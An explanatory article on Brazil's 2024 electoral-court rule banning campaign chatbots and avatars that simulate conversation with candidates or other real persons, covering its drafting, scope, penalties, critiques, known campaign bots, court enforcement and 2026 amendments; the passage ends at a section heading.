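# Brazil's 2024 ban on campaign chatbots and avatars that impersonate candidates

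## How the rule was written, January to March 2024

On 27 February 2024 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), barred election campaigns from using chatbots, avatars or other synthetic content to simulate a conversation with a candidate or any other real person. The ban is Article 9-B, paragraph 3, of Resolution 23.610, the TSE's standing resolution on electoral advertising. Campaigns may still use a chatbot to talk to voters if they disclose it and it does not pose as a real person. The rule first applied in the October 2024 municipal elections. The TSE adopted it alongside two broader measures: a duty to label campaign material made with AI, and a ban on deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy.

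### Why a court writes campaign rules

The TSE runs Brazil's elections, judges the resulting disputes and issues binding rules for them. Its rule-making power comes from Article 105 of the Elections Law of 1997. The opinion behind the amending resolution, number 23.732, quotes this article, and the court published both documents in the official gazette of 4 March 2024 (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2024). Article 105 lets the court issue the instructions needed to carry out the law, but only after hearing the political parties in public. The court may not use these instructions to restrict rights or create penalties that the law lacks. It must issue them by 5 March of the election year, because a later resolution cannot govern the next election.

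The TSE keeps a set of standing resolutions and amends them before each election. The one on electoral advertising dates from December 2019. A 2016 resolution lists the grounds on which the court may amend these resolutions, including a new statute, a change in case law, and technological development in the equipment and services used in elections. Justice Cármen Lúcia, who drafted the 2024 rules, copied the whole list into her opinion without saying which ground covered the articles on AI.

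In the 2024 elections, voters in 5,569 municipalities were to choose mayors and councillors. Verfassungsblog's *Brazilian Judges Regulate Elections … and AI* (2024) puts the electorate at more than 150 million and describes municipal elections as the TSE's usual testing ground for new regulation. AI was a new subject for the court, and according to the Brazilian outlet MundoCoop, it had not been a consideration at the previous election.

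### The draft and the contribution on chatbots

The work began in 2023, when the TSE's president, Justice Alexandre de Moraes, put Cármen Lúcia in charge of preparing the rules for the coming year. She was the TSE's vice-president and, like Moraes, a justice of the Supreme Federal Court. Staff from her office and from the TSE's departments, including information technology, formed a working group. On 19 December the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2023) announced public hearings for 23 to 25 January.

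The court also accepted written suggestions for changes to the drafts through an online form, which was open from 4 to 19 January, according to Rede Onda Digital's *TSE convoca eleitor para opinar sobre pesquisas eleitorais e eleições de 2024*. Any individual or organization could use it, according to O Jacaré's *Sugestões sobre regras para eleições municipais podem ser feitas até hoje* (2024). Band Amazonas' *Combate à violência política de gênero será prioridade nas Eleições 2024* (2024) reported that parties, public bodies, companies, academics and civil society groups spoke at the hearings, in person or by video. The hearing on electoral advertising was held on 25 January.

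The draft that went to that hearing did not yet mention chatbots. Its Article 9-B required an explicit and prominent notice on campaign material fabricated or manipulated with digital technology, including AI, to create, replace, merge or overlay images or sounds. The notice had to state that the material was fabricated or manipulated and identify the technology used. According to O Jacaré, the draft was motivated by concern about faked pictures and voices that attribute false statements to candidates or election officials.

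The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Análise de Contribuições*, a long table, sets each suggestion beside the draft and Cármen Lúcia's verdict. Among the suggestions she rejected, one would have allowed deepfakes in campaign advertising as long as a clear warning came first, and another would have forbidden all digital manipulation except improvements to picture or sound quality. Other rejected suggestions included independent audits of campaign AI systems, a ban on AI in attack advertising and microtargeting, and deleting the article altogether.

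She accepted the entry on chatbots. It had two sentences:

- Campaigns could use chatbots or digital avatars of candidates to communicate with voters only in the form of questions and answers programmed in advance.
- Nobody could create chatbots that stand in for candidates and communicate through text from large language models, the AI systems that compose new replies instead of picking them from a stored list.

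The table's draft-text column contains only a note that no counterpart existed, and its verdict column contains one word, "Acatar" (accept).

It is not clear who proposed it, because the table has no column for names. The table also has no column for reasons, although contributors evidently supplied them, since several entries carry a note that the sender had pasted the justification into the space meant for the proposed wording. IRIS, an internet research institute in Belo Horizonte, can be ruled out because its published submission proposed nothing on chatbots. *Fortalecendo mecanismos e comunicações digitais para uma eleição democrática* (Rocillo and Gomes, 2024) sets out the institute's proposals article by article, with a justification for each. IRIS wanted the duty to disclose AI to fall on people who pay to promote political content, because it considered policing every user who posts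 about an election unworkable.

### What the court changed

The adopted paragraph addresses the same subject as that contribution but keeps little of its wording. It applies the labelling duty in the article's opening clause to chatbots, avatars and synthetic content that a campaign uses as intermediaries in communicating with individuals. It also forbids simulating a conversation with the candidate or another real person.

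The biggest change from the contributor's proposal is that the adopted text does not distinguish between scripted and generated answers. This made the court's rule stricter about impersonation. The contributor would have allowed an animated likeness of a candidate for mayor to answer twenty stored questions in words the campaign wrote and checked. The adopted text has no exception for scripts, so the campaign breaks the rule if the figure gives voters the impression of talking with the candidate. The court was apparently more lenient about the technology. The contributor's first sentence is loosely worded, but on a broad reading it confined every candidate's chatbot to a script. That would have excluded an assistant that runs on a large language model, even if it was presented as the campaign's software. Under the adopted paragraph, the campaign may run such an assistant with a label.

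The two texts also seem to address different problems. A campaign can vouch for answers it has written in advance, while a language model may produce a promise the candidate never made or a position the candidate never took, so a rule that separates scripts from generated text is mostly about control over content. The adopted paragraph targets the impersonation itself, whether a person or a model wrote the words. It is also probably easier to enforce, because a voter or a judge can see whether a bot is posing as the candidate but may be unable to tell whether an answer came from a script or a model.

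The court added the disclosure requirement, at least for chatbots, as the contributor had not asked for one. It also added protection for any "other real person". The proposal covered only bots that stood in for candidates, so a campaign could still have offered voters a chat with an imitation of a party leader, a former president or a popular singer. The court also widened the range of media. The contributor's second sentence dealt with generated text, whereas the resolution defines synthetic content as image, video, audio, text or virtual object.

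Cármen Lúcia's opinion partly explains why a proposal marked "accept" could come out so different. She wrote that the court had taken up the ideas in the accepted suggestions without reproducing their wording. In at least one case, however, the court kept the wording too. Another accepted contribution asked it to narrow the labelling duty from digitally manipulated content in general to "synthetic multimedia content" generated with AI, and that phrase appears almost unchanged in the final article. Her opinion does not explain why the distinction between scripts and language models disappeared from the chatbot paragraph, or who suggested protecting people other than candidates.

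The TSE received 397 suggestions on the advertising resolution as a whole, which covers much more than AI. It accepted 58 in full and 96 in part, and refused 243. The partly accepted suggestions included ideas from the TSE's own justices and specialists in digital technology, as well as from the public. Cármen Lúcia said the refused suggestions conflicted with the constitution, statute or case law, offered no technical improvement, or did not suit the purpose of the rules. She also noted that some repeated what was in the draft.

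### The vote and publication

The amended resolution came before the full court on 27 February, one of twelve sets of election rules on the agenda that day. Seven justices sat: Moraes, Cármen Lúcia, Nunes Marques, Raul Araújo, Isabel Gallotti, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and André Ramos Tavares. The minutes record approval by majority, but no justice voted against the chatbot rule. Azevedo Marques dissented only on a clause about paid search results, which stops campaigns from buying an opponent's name as a keyword, even to promote themselves.

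The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2024) released the texts in a special edition of its gazette on Friday 1 March, with Monday 4 March as the official date of publication. The resolution took effect that Monday, one day before the statutory deadline. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, named the regulation of AI and a new resolution consolidating electoral offences as the two most innovative subjects in the package.

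### The reasons on record

Cármen Lúcia gave no argument for the chatbot rule in her written opinion. She listed the main changes to the advertising resolution in eleven lettered items, and the rule takes up one clause of the tenth, between the labelling duty and the deepfake ban. The clause only restates the restriction. In the same list, she did justify the new duties of application providers, the companies that run social networks, messaging apps and other internet services. She called these duties indispensable and derived them from the companies' duty of care and social function. Her slides for the session, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Instruções para as Eleições 2024* (2024), repeat the chatbot clause in nearly the same words and add no reason.

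In public, the two justices spoke about AI in general. According to JURIST's *Brazil electoral authority warns against employing artificial intelligence in electoral campaigning* (2024), Cármen Lúcia stressed the need to understand how new technologies influence voters, and said that technology would not be used to undermine democracy or voters' freedoms. Moraes spoke mostly about punishment. ThePrint reported that, the day after the vote, he warned that candidates who used AI to harm opponents and twist information in order to win would lose their registration, or their mandate if already elected. According to Tabata Viapiana of the news site Brazil Reports, he also told reporters that the court now had effective tools against distorted advertising, anti-democratic speech and AI fakes that attribute to people words they never spoke. He said the measures were necessary to protect candidates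 and, above all, voters' choices.

These reasons fit the deepfake ban better than the chatbot rule. A candidate who commissions a chatbot in their own likeness has agreed to it, and the chatbot need not attack anyone or say anything false. Moraes's remark about words that a person did not say comes closest to explaining the chatbot rule, because a language model that answers in a candidate's name composes sentences the candidate never spoke. But that would not explain a ban on scripted avatars whose every line the candidate has approved. Cármen Lúcia's concern for the voter's freedom could cover those too, if the harm is that voters mistakenly believe they are talking to the candidate. That is a reasonable guess at the paragraph's purpose and it matches the wording, but neither justice stated it in the opinion or in these remarks.

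In the press, MundoCoop attributed the court's AI rules to Congress's failure to regulate the subject and to a wish to protect voters' ability to make a well-informed decision. Cármen Lúcia did not mention congressional inaction in her opinion. She presented the amendments as part of the ordinary revision that the court carries out before each election, due by 5 March.

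## What the rule forbids and what campaigns may still do with AI

The chatbot rule is a single sentence in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024). It covers chatbots, avatars and synthetic content used "as a device to mediate campaign communication with natural persons". The first half applies the labelling duty, and the second bans simulated conversation.

### The wording

The 2024 amendments define AI and synthetic content but not chatbots or avatars. Mato Grosso's regional electoral court (TRE-MT) defined the latter two in its training slides. It describes a chatbot as a conversation program based on natural language processing, and an avatar as a fictional character, humanoid or not, made for communication. Synthetic content is the broadest of these terms because it can include material generated or significantly modified by digital technology other than AI.

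The software must also mediate campaign communication, that is, stand between the campaign and its audience. The rule therefore does not cover a model that drafts speeches or sorts polling data for staff. The Portuguese word for "device", *artifício*, can also mean a trick, so a lawyer might argue that the rule covers only deceptive bots. But Cármen Lúcia's summary in her opinion omits the word and refers simply to chatbots and avatars that mediate the campaign's communication, which favours the neutral meaning. "Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, rather than companies or other organizations, so the rule is not limited to registered voters.

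The labelling duty in Article 9-B's opening clause covers images and sounds created or altered by AI, and the notice must name the technology, as in the draft. The duty does not cover text on its own, so a campaign apparently need not label a leaflet whose text came from a language model. A text chatbot needs a label because the chatbot rule brings it under the duty by cross-reference. The cross-reference could be read more narrowly, as applying only to bots that produce images or sounds, but it would then add nothing, because the opening clause already covers those.

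The form of the notice depends on the medium. An audio message must open with it, and a still image must carry it as a watermark and repeat it in the audio description. Video must meet both requirements, and printed material must carry the notice on every page or side that uses AI content. For text chats, the resolution requires only that the notice suit the medium, which presumably means a message at the start of the conversation.

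### Labels and consent

A label does not make a simulated conversation lawful. The first half of the sentence already requires labels, so if a label were enough, the second half would forbid nothing more. The paragraph also does not require deception. A voter who knowingly chats with "the AI version of the candidate" is still having a simulated conversation with the candidate. The notes on Article 9-B in Instituto Sivis' *Regulação eleitoral digital comentada* (2024), by Aurea Maria de Carvalho and Elder Maia Goltzman, likewise treat disclosure and the ban on simulation as separate conditions.

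The chatbot rule probably applies even when the candidate has consented. It lacks the deepfake ban's words "even with authorization", so one could infer that consent matters. But the rule's most obvious target is a campaign bot that imitates the campaign's own candidate, who will nearly always have approved it. With an exception for consent, the rule would forbid little except imitations of opponents and unwilling third parties.

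Carvalho and Goltzman also go further than the resolution's wording when they write that the technology may not simulate real dialogues like those in ChatGPT and Gemini, because many people lack digital literacy and this could interfere with how they vote. On that view, even a labelled assistant with its own name might be unlawful if it converses too freely. But the resolution forbids simulating a conversation with a real person, and a bot can converse fluently without doing so. TRE-MT took the narrower view in its slides. It told campaigns that they could use bots and avatars if they warned users that the exchange was synthetic, made clear that the answers were automatic, and did not simulate dialogue with the candidate or any other real person.

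### Permitted and forbidden uses

A campaign needs no label when it uses AI to improve image or sound quality, or to make logos, visual-identity graphics and short idents for its broadcasts. The exemption also covers customary campaign marketing techniques. The resolution's example is a montage that puts candidates and supporters into what looks like a single photograph. TRE-MT added noise removal, corrections to focus and light, and false studio backgrounds to the exempt uses. It excluded digital rejuvenation and beautification, which therefore need a label. Even a label may not be enough in a video, since making a living candidate look younger to win votes seems to meet the definition of a deepfake.

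Campaigns may use other synthetic images and sounds, as well as a bot that speaks as the campaign's assistant, as long as all of these are labeled. For images and sounds, the notice that social networks attach to AI posts may be enough. The resolution requires the label to name the technology used, and Carvalho and Goltzman point out that the networks' notice usually reads only "Created by AI", but they think it serves the purpose of the rule on Instagram and TikTok.

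Campaigns have less room to use AI-generated audio and video than Article 9-B suggests. Its opening clause refers to AI-generated images and sounds, but the deepfake ban in Article 9-C prohibits any synthetic recording of a person, even an invented one, that helps or harms a candidacy. That leaves landscapes, objects, animated charts and plainly non-human characters. Still pictures of people also remain possible with a label, because the deepfake ban mentions only audio and video. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, Coura, Liz and Gomes object that the resolution treats similar situations inconsistently. They consider the division between deepfakes and other AI content inadequate because generative AI can now produce without any source footage what once required altering an existing video.

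Simulated conversations and deepfakes are illegal even when labeled. More broadly, the opening clause of Article 9-C prohibits, with or without a label, fabricated or manipulated content that spreads notoriously untrue or out-of-context facts and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election. This clause applies whether or not AI was used, so a crudely edited photograph can breach it.

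### The chatbot rule and the deepfake ban

The two prohibitions overlap, but neither contains the other.

| | Chatbot rule | Deepfake ban |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Any, including text | Audio, video or both |
| People covered | The candidate or another real person | Living, dead or fictitious people |
| Forbidden act | Simulating a conversation | Creating, replacing or altering an image or voice |
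| Context | Campaign communication with individuals | Helping or harming a candidacy |
| Consent | Not mentioned | Makes no difference |

The chatbot rule matters most for text, because a written exchange contains no image or voice and so falls outside the deepfake ban, however closely it imitates the candidate. The deepfake ban does apply to one-way messages, such as a synthetic recording in which the candidate greets voters by name. The chatbot rule probably does not, since it is hard to call a recording a conversation if nobody can reply.

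It is less clear whether the chatbot rule covers the dead. "Real" most naturally means "not invented", so the rule could cover a text bot that answers as a deceased president. But Article 9-C lists the living, the dead and the fictitious separately, so a campaign could argue that the court would have mentioned the dead in the chatbot rule if it had meant to include them.

Neither prohibition seems to require that the imitation fool anyone. In his notes on Article 9-C for Instituto Sivis, Goltzman imagines a video in which Leonardo DiCaprio and Cher ask for votes in accent-free Portuguese. He would apply the deepfake ban even though most voters would recognize the video as fake, because a judge deciding what is obviously unreal would be relying on a personal view of what other people can detect. A Brazilian judgment in the Election Judgments collection contains the similar argument that the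 ban is objective, so altering digital content for electoral purposes is enough to violate it, without proof that the content could mislead voters.

### Five cases

Official guidance did not always help with borderline bots. The 2024 *Manual de Propaganda Eleitoral* from Sergipe's regional electoral court (TRE-SE) repeated the chatbot paragraph almost word for word and gave no examples. The cases below use an imaginary candidate for mayor, Ana Souza.

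**A labelled assistant that answers from the manifesto.** The bot introduces itself as an automated assistant of the Souza campaign, names the technology and explains her proposals. The rule's wording clearly allows this. Only Carvalho and Goltzman's broader reading casts doubt on it, and only if the bot converses as freely as ChatGPT. If the model invents a damaging claim about an opponent, Article 9-C might also apply. It covers content fabricated "to spread" falsehoods, and whether a bot's unintended error fits that description is open to interpretation.

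The campaign may not run a text bot that writes as "I, Ana Souza", because the bot simulates a conversation with the candidate. This holds even if the bot is labeled or gives answers that Souza wrote herself. The deepfake ban does not apply, so only the chatbot rule prohibits the bot.

A talking avatar with Souza's synthetic face or voice breaches both prohibitions if it answers questions, even if she consented to it. The deepfake ban applies despite consent, so the avatar is prohibited however one interprets the chatbot rule's silence on consent. If the avatar only delivers a recorded speech, it probably doesn't simulate a conversation, but it is still a deepfake. A cartoon Souza that chats in writing would also breach the chatbot rule, since a drawing can pose as the candidate as well as a photograph can. Whether a moving, speaking cartoon counts as her "image" under the deepfake ban is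 debatable.

The rule's wording allows a labeled, text-only bot with an invented persona, such as a hypothetical "Bia, the virtual volunteer", because Bia is not a real person. The local news site Itabira Online left out the word "real" when it reported that bots could not simulate dialogue with the candidate or "any other person". That version would exclude Bia as well.

Giving Bia a realistic face and a voice makes the case much harder. The deepfake ban covers fictitious people, which Goltzman takes to include a human figure who never existed. TRE-MT also read the ban as covering synthetic representations of humans, while allowing AI for clearly fictional content, yet its slides define permitted avatars as characters that may be humanoid. A plainly non-human character, such as a talking capybara, would probably satisfy both readings. A strict reading of the ban on creating a fictitious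 person's voice might prohibit even that, but it would leave little of Article 9-B's permission for avatars. A cautious campaign would keep Bia to text or make her plainly non-human.

The chatbot rule does not apply to **staff who reply by hand in Souza's name**. Its ban on simulation appears in a sentence about chatbots, avatars and synthetic content, and a press officer typing on a phone is none of these. This is the oddest of the five results, because the voter may be just as mistaken about who is answering as in the case of the text bot. If the press officer pastes in replies from a language model, whether the rule applies becomes a matter of interpretation. Generated text is synthetic content, and using it to carry on a conversation as Souza comes close to what the rule forbids, even if a human presses "send".

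### Penalties

If the labelling duty or the chatbot rule is breached, Article 9-B, paragraph 4, requires immediate removal of the content or shutdown of the communication service, either on the application provider's own initiative or by court order. A messaging company could therefore switch off a bot that posed as a candidate without waiting for a complaint or a court order.

Under Article 9-E, providers are also jointly liable in civil and administrative law if, during the election period, they fail to immediately remove content that breaches the labelling requirements. This covers an unlabelled bot, but arguably not a properly labelled one that speaks as the candidate, because that bot breaches the ban on simulation rather than the labelling requirements. In 2026, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* extended the liability to synthetic content that breaches the resolution's prohibitions.

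The most serious penalty is loss of the candidate's registration or, after the election, of the mandate. A violation can lead to this penalty because paragraph 4 allows an inquiry under Article 9-C, paragraph 2, which classifies deepfakes and harmful fabricated content as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. That provision also calls for an inquiry under Article 323, paragraph 1, of the Electoral Code, which makes it an offence to produce, offer or sell video with false content about parties or candidates.

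A simulated conversation alone is probably not enough to remove a candidate from office. Article 9-C, paragraph 2, treats breaches of Article 9-C as abuse, while Article 9-B only allows for an inquiry. A talking avatar would breach both articles, but a truthful text bot would breach only Article 9-B. Even for deepfakes, TRE-MT said that loss of mandate is possible but that judges must consider whether it is proportionate, and Goltzman wrote that a minor use without serious harm should not lead to it.

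Fines raise a similar problem because Article 9-H, which allows a fine under Article 57-D of the Elections Law in addition to removal, includes Article 9-C in its list of breaches but omits Article 9-B. Carvalho and Goltzman conclude that courts cannot fine a campaign for a missing label, because neither the statute nor the resolution provides for such a fine and only a statute could. By the same reasoning, courts cannot fine a campaign for breaching the chatbot rule alone. TRE-MT's slide on chatbots nevertheless mentioned a fine as a possible addition to removal. The regional electoral court of Paraíba, TRE-PB, held that the fine applies to unlabelled AI-manipulated advertising that spreads electoral disinformation, but it found the breach in Article 9-C. A campaign could thus be fined if its bot poses as the candidate and also spreads falsehoods, but if the bot only recites the manifesto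 in the first person, a court would most likely just order its removal.

### Before the campaign begins

Electoral advertising was lawful only from 16 August 2024, but the chatbot rule also applied before then. Article 3-C extends Article 9-B, including its paragraphs, to political and electoral content outside the campaign period, so far as each provision is applicable. The resolution defines such content broadly, including material about parties, elected offices, officeholders, government proposals and bills.

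A politician who plans to run for mayor cannot avoid the rule by launching a chatbot or avatar of themselves in May, before anyone is formally a candidate, because the politician is already a "real person". Limiting the rule to the campaign period on the grounds that it governs "campaign communication" would make Article 3-C's reference to the paragraphs of Article 9-B largely pointless for chatbots. The phrase is a stronger argument for exempting a city hall bot that answers questions about rubbish collection in the mayor's name. Its messages may concern an office holder, and so count as political content, without being part of any campaign.

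## Reactions and enforcement in the 2024 municipal elections

Most commentary on the TSE's AI rules in 2024 and 2025 focused on deepfakes and usually just restated the chatbot rule in a sentence. DFRLab's *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024), an analysis by a research group that tracks online disinformation, gives the rule one such sentence. Santano (2025), in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, listed it among the resolution's five main points. Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, named it as one of four novelties and then turned to court cases on manipulated media. Alexander Coelho, a lawyer who specializes in digital law, called the AI rules as a whole a significant step but not a definitive solution, because methods of abuse evolve along with the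 technology.

The restatements differ in ways that could have misled a campaign. DFRLab, Leite and Azeredo, and Itabira Online all left out the word "real". *Current Challenges in Digital Elections* (Kira, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes the ban as also covering simulated interactions with a candidate's "representatives", which might include an ordinary campaign assistant. *Construindo Consensos* (Caballero, Ammon and colleagues, 2024) states the rule correctly in one place, but its closing summary, credited to the TSE's website, refers to simulating the candidate's voice, so a reader might conclude that text bots are exempt. Santano placed the rule in Article 9-C, as did Kira and colleagues, and breaches of that article can lead to a candidate losing the mandate.

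### Arguments about the rule

The usual defence of the rule is that it protects voters from deception. Caballero and colleagues briefly gave this as its purpose. Kira and colleagues added that automated interactions could distort voters' perceptions of who the candidates are. TRE-MT told campaigns that the restriction was meant to stop bots from passing as real profiles and spreading disinformation. None of them spelled out the harm. For example, a voter who asks about a clinic and believes that the candidate wrote the reply may take it as a personal promise.

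This defence holds only if a label would not be enough. Leite and Azeredo, writing about the labelling duty in general, argued that voters see so many notices online that many will ignore AI labels, as they already ignore cookie warnings and terms of use. If so, a labelled imitation of a candidate would mislead people almost as much as an unlabelled one. They cited no experiment, and a notice at the start of a chat may be harder to miss than a watermark in the corner of a picture.

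The best argument that the rule is too broad comes from cases where nobody seems to have been fooled. Caballero and colleagues described "AI Yoon", a South Korean candidate's avatar that gave answers written by his campaign staff. It became popular because it used simple language aimed at young voters. A Brazilian campaign could not use such an avatar, even with a label and a fully approved script. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024), produced with the research laboratory Aláfia Lab, raised a similar doubt about the deepfake ban. Bruno Reis, the mayor of Salvador, had posted a video that put his face on the body of a man dancing to his campaign jingle. The report called the video a kind of self-parody that challenged the idea that deepfakes are necessarily harmful.

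Data Privacy Brasil did not extend this criticism to the chatbot rule, which it read as allowing disclosed bots that impersonate nobody. On that reading, the rule restricts campaigns only modestly, since an assistant with its own name can use language as simple as AI Yoon's. The campaign loses the candidate's face and first-person voice, which may attract voters but could also mislead them.

Critics who found the resolution vague were mostly objecting to provisions other than the chatbot ban. Leite and Azeredo objected that it defines synthetic content as "significantly modified" material without saying what counts as significant. That hardly matters for chatbots, which the rule mentions by name. Kira and colleagues asked for working definitions of "deepfake", "virality" and "systematic risk", but not of "simulation", the word on which most chatbot cases depend, although their own paraphrase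 shows how easily its scope can shift.

Kira and colleagues also reported doubts about whether the TSE had the authority to make such rules. Congress had spent years on a bill to regulate online platforms. The Senate approved it in 2020, and it nearly reached a vote in May 2023 before its supporters gave up. Opponents called such regulation censorship. There is a serious case that judges should not settle a question that divides elected legislators, especially judges who will also decide the resulting disputes. But the bill dealt with platforms, so its failure does not mean that Congress had rejected a limit on campaign bots.

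The TSE could also point to Article 57-J of the Elections Law, cited by Caballero and colleagues, which requires the court to regulate online campaigning in light of the technological tools available at each election. A rule on campaign chatbots fits that mandate fairly well. Kira and colleagues were broadly sympathetic to the court's approach, and seven of the eight had sat on its advisory committee on digital integrity with Moraes and Cármen Lúcia, but they still urged Congress to legislate. A general AI bill passed the Senate in December 2024, but Santano noted that it was still before a committee of the lower house in September 2025.

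The duty to remove unlawful content immediately drew more practical objections. Google and Meta had asked the TSE not to hold them responsible for what users post, according to DFRLab, and the court refused. Leite and Azeredo thought that immediate removal might be technically impossible in some cases and would encourage companies to delete lawful material. In their example, a politician falsely reports an embarrassing old video as AI-generated, and a frightened company takes it down. They proposed giving the person who posted the content 12 or 24 hours to respond, except in flagrant cases such as incitement to violence. A rival could also falsely report a lawful chatbot, but the company could check the complaint by sending the bot a few messages.

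### The bots that campaigns used

Data Privacy Brasil and its partners tracked AI use from 16 August to 31 October 2024 by searching platforms, press reports and fact-checks. They named three campaign chatbots.

Tabata Amaral, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo, launched a WhatsApp bot called "Rita" at the end of August to answer voters' questions. In Belo Horizonte, the mayoral candidate Bruno Engler had a bot that publicized his proposals. Rodrigues (2025) gave its name as "Vot22" in a presentation for Data Privacy Brasil. Both names suggest that the campaigns presented the bots as software rather than as the candidates. That would satisfy the ban on simulation if the bots kept those identities in conversation. Data Privacy Brasil did not report whether the bots carried the required notice.

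Pedro Markun, a programmer and activist who ran for São Paulo's city council, presented the third bot, "Lex", as his partner in the candidacy. According to TrendWatching's *Hybrid human-AI candidate makes bid for city council in São Paulo*, Lex was a large language model developed for the campaign and billed as Brazil's first legislative AI. It was supposed to analyse data, draft policy, monitor contracts and talk directly with citizens. Ned (2024), in *Pedro Markun Delivers a New Approach to Brazilian Politics*, added that it would study bus routes and help handle pothole repair requests faster. Both articles described plans made before the official campaign. Data Privacy Brasil later confirmed that Markun had developed the chatbot and that it "ran for office alongside the programmer".

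The ban's wording seems to allow Lex, as long as it did not answer in Markun's name. Like the imaginary "Bia", Lex was not a real person, and the campaign advertised it as an AI.

An opponent could argue that if the campaign presented Markun and Lex as a single candidacy, a conversation with Lex could look like a conversation with the candidate. This argument seems weak, because the law recognized only Markun as a candidate and the point of the campaign was that Lex was a different kind of being. Carvalho and Goltzman's objection to bots that converse too freely would be a bigger problem for Lex, as would a realistic human face or voice. None of these accounts mentions a complaint or ruling against Lex, so no court is known to have tested these arguments.

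The documented chatbot errors in the 2024 election came from general-purpose assistants. Data Privacy Brasil reported that Google's Gemini generated a false claim that Engler's opponent, Fuad Noman, had won in the first round. Meta's assistant gave the wrong party for São Paulo's mayor, Ricardo Nunes. The chatbot rule did not apply to either assistant because neither company was speaking for a campaign.

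### What the courts decided

Three studies examined how electoral courts handled AI in 2024. None reports a case under the chatbot rule.

| Study | Period in 2024 | Search term | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caballero and colleagues | March to 19 September | "Deepfake" and variants | 57 found, 56 examined |
| Data Privacy Brasil | 16 August to 7 October | "Artificial intelligence" | 60 mapped |
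| Leite and Azeredo | 1 March to 31 December | "Artificial intelligence" | 310 found, 8 discussed |

This evidence is weaker than the totals suggest, because nobody searched for "chatbot", "avatar" or the resolution's phrase for simulated conversation. Caballero and colleagues would have found a chatbot case only if the decision also used the word "deepfake". Their sample also ended early, with 51 of the decisions concerning material from before the official campaign and only two concerning the campaign itself. Leite and Azeredo covered the whole election but did not sort their 310 decisions by type, and the eight they discussed all involved manipulated images, video or sound. They also left out rulings by single judges, so they would have missed any case in which a local judge shut down a bot and the campaign did not appeal.

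The courts enforced the labelling duty. In Teresina, Judge José Maria de Araújo suspended a candidate's broadcast because it did not disclose that AI had produced the music. Most of the cases that the studies describe, however, were disputes over whether a manipulated image or recording was harmful or convincing enough to prohibit.

São Paulo's regional court found no breach in a video that showed the mayoral candidate Pablo Marçal in a prison cell, because it considered the scene a simple overlay of images that could not mislead voters. A judge in Tauá took a similar view of a video with a flying saucer. The regional court of Maranhão took a stricter view of a video with fake audio of politicians confessing that they belonged to a corrupt gang. The court said the editing might look crude to lawyers, but the audience was a town of 45,160 voters with varied levels of education.

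If judges treated chatbots the same way, they might tolerate an obviously comic imitation of a candidate, even though the rule does not require deception. Kira and colleagues blamed the inconsistent decisions on the lack of a working definition of a deepfake. A text bot that writes as the candidate should cause less disagreement, because judges do not have to assess how realistic an image is.

WhatsApp cases also raised the difficulty of proving how widely a message had spread. Of the decisions that Caballero and colleagues examined, 22 dealt with messaging apps. Sergipe's regional court accepted that a video with a candidate's faked voice was manipulated, but allowed it because there was no proof that it had spread widely. The court relied on earlier TSE rulings that messages in WhatsApp groups are generally not irregular advertising unless they reach a large audience or harm equality between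 candidates. Other courts found wide circulation more readily. Maranhão's court pointed to an open group with more than 700 members, and a judge in Pernambuco relied on WhatsApp's "frequently forwarded" label.

These tests don't suit chatbots well, because each conversation has one reader and nobody needs to forward it, yet a campaign can hold thousands at once. A court could count the bot's users or treat the bot as a service offered to the public. The second approach seems better because the resolution provides for shutting down a "communication service" as well as removing content.

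### Why no case is known

Low use probably explains most of the silence. Many people had expected widespread use of AI, but Data Privacy Brasil found only isolated cases, most of which had little effect. Campaigns mainly used the technology for jingles. Santano's team monitored 975 TikTok accounts and ran keyword searches, but found only 20 videos they suspected of using AI. This supports the finding of low use, though a study of short videos could not have found a bot on WhatsApp.

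Compliance may also partly explain why the three known bots had names of their own instead of posing as candidates. But campaigns did not generally obey the AI rules. Marçal posted an unlabelled deepfake on X, and Reis posted his dancing videos on TikTok without a label. If many campaigns had wanted chatbots that posed as their candidates, at least a few would probably have tried it.

Poor detection is harder to rule out. Data Privacy Brasil said AI was difficult to identify, especially in audio sent on messaging apps. In Fortaleza, experts disagreed about whether a recording of a mayoral candidate was fake. A chatbot that poses as a candidate is easier to expose, because anyone can message it and save the replies. It also has to be advertised to win votes, and rival campaigns, which often sued over far less, would be looking for it. A prominent candidate in a large city is therefore unlikely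 to have broken the rule unnoticed. In a small town, a bot could have posed as the candidate to a few hundred voters without journalists or lawyers noticing.

When Caballero and colleagues finished their research in September 2024, the TSE's public repository of decisions on electoral disinformation was empty. Kira and colleagues later recommended that the TSE commission and publish a full assessment of how the 2024 resolution had been enforced. An assessment that included unappealed orders from local judges could show whether any court had shut down a campaign bot.

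## The 2026 election: new chatbot limits and the Bolsonaro avatar ruling

The chatbot rule stayed in force for the general election of October 2026, when Brazilians voted for president, governors and legislators. Resolution 23.755, approved on 2 March, added two paragraphs to Article 9-B but left paragraph 3, which contains the chatbot rule, unchanged. The TSE also revised paragraph 4, whose penalties still cover the chatbot rule.

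Justice Nunes Marques drafted the amendments after a public hearing on 4 February and 326 suggestions on electoral advertising. The vote was unanimous. He presented the changes as consistent with Cármen Lúcia's 2024 text and denied that they were a package of threats and punishments. His opinion does not discuss campaign chatbots, but two of the smaller changes could affect campaigns that use them.

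Under the new Article 9-I, a judge may make the campaign prove that its content is lawful if the complainant would find it excessively hard to prove digital manipulation. The campaign must then show how it used AI, at which stages, and that the information is true. The rule covers complaints under Article 9-B, so if a campaign claimed that a press officer had typed every reply sent in the candidate's name, a judge could apparently ask it to prove that.

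The other change, Article 38-A, concerns social media profiles that don't belong to a real person. Courts may remove an automated profile if it repeatedly commits electoral crimes or spreads falsehoods that could damage the integrity of the election. A labelled bot with an invented persona, like the imaginary volunteer "Bia", would not meet that condition just by being invented. But the article also lets platforms delete fake or automated profiles themselves, without repeating the misconduct condition. ARTIGO 19 (2026), a freedom-of-expression organization, discussed these account removals and providers' liability for user posts in its note on the resolution.

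### The bar on voting advice

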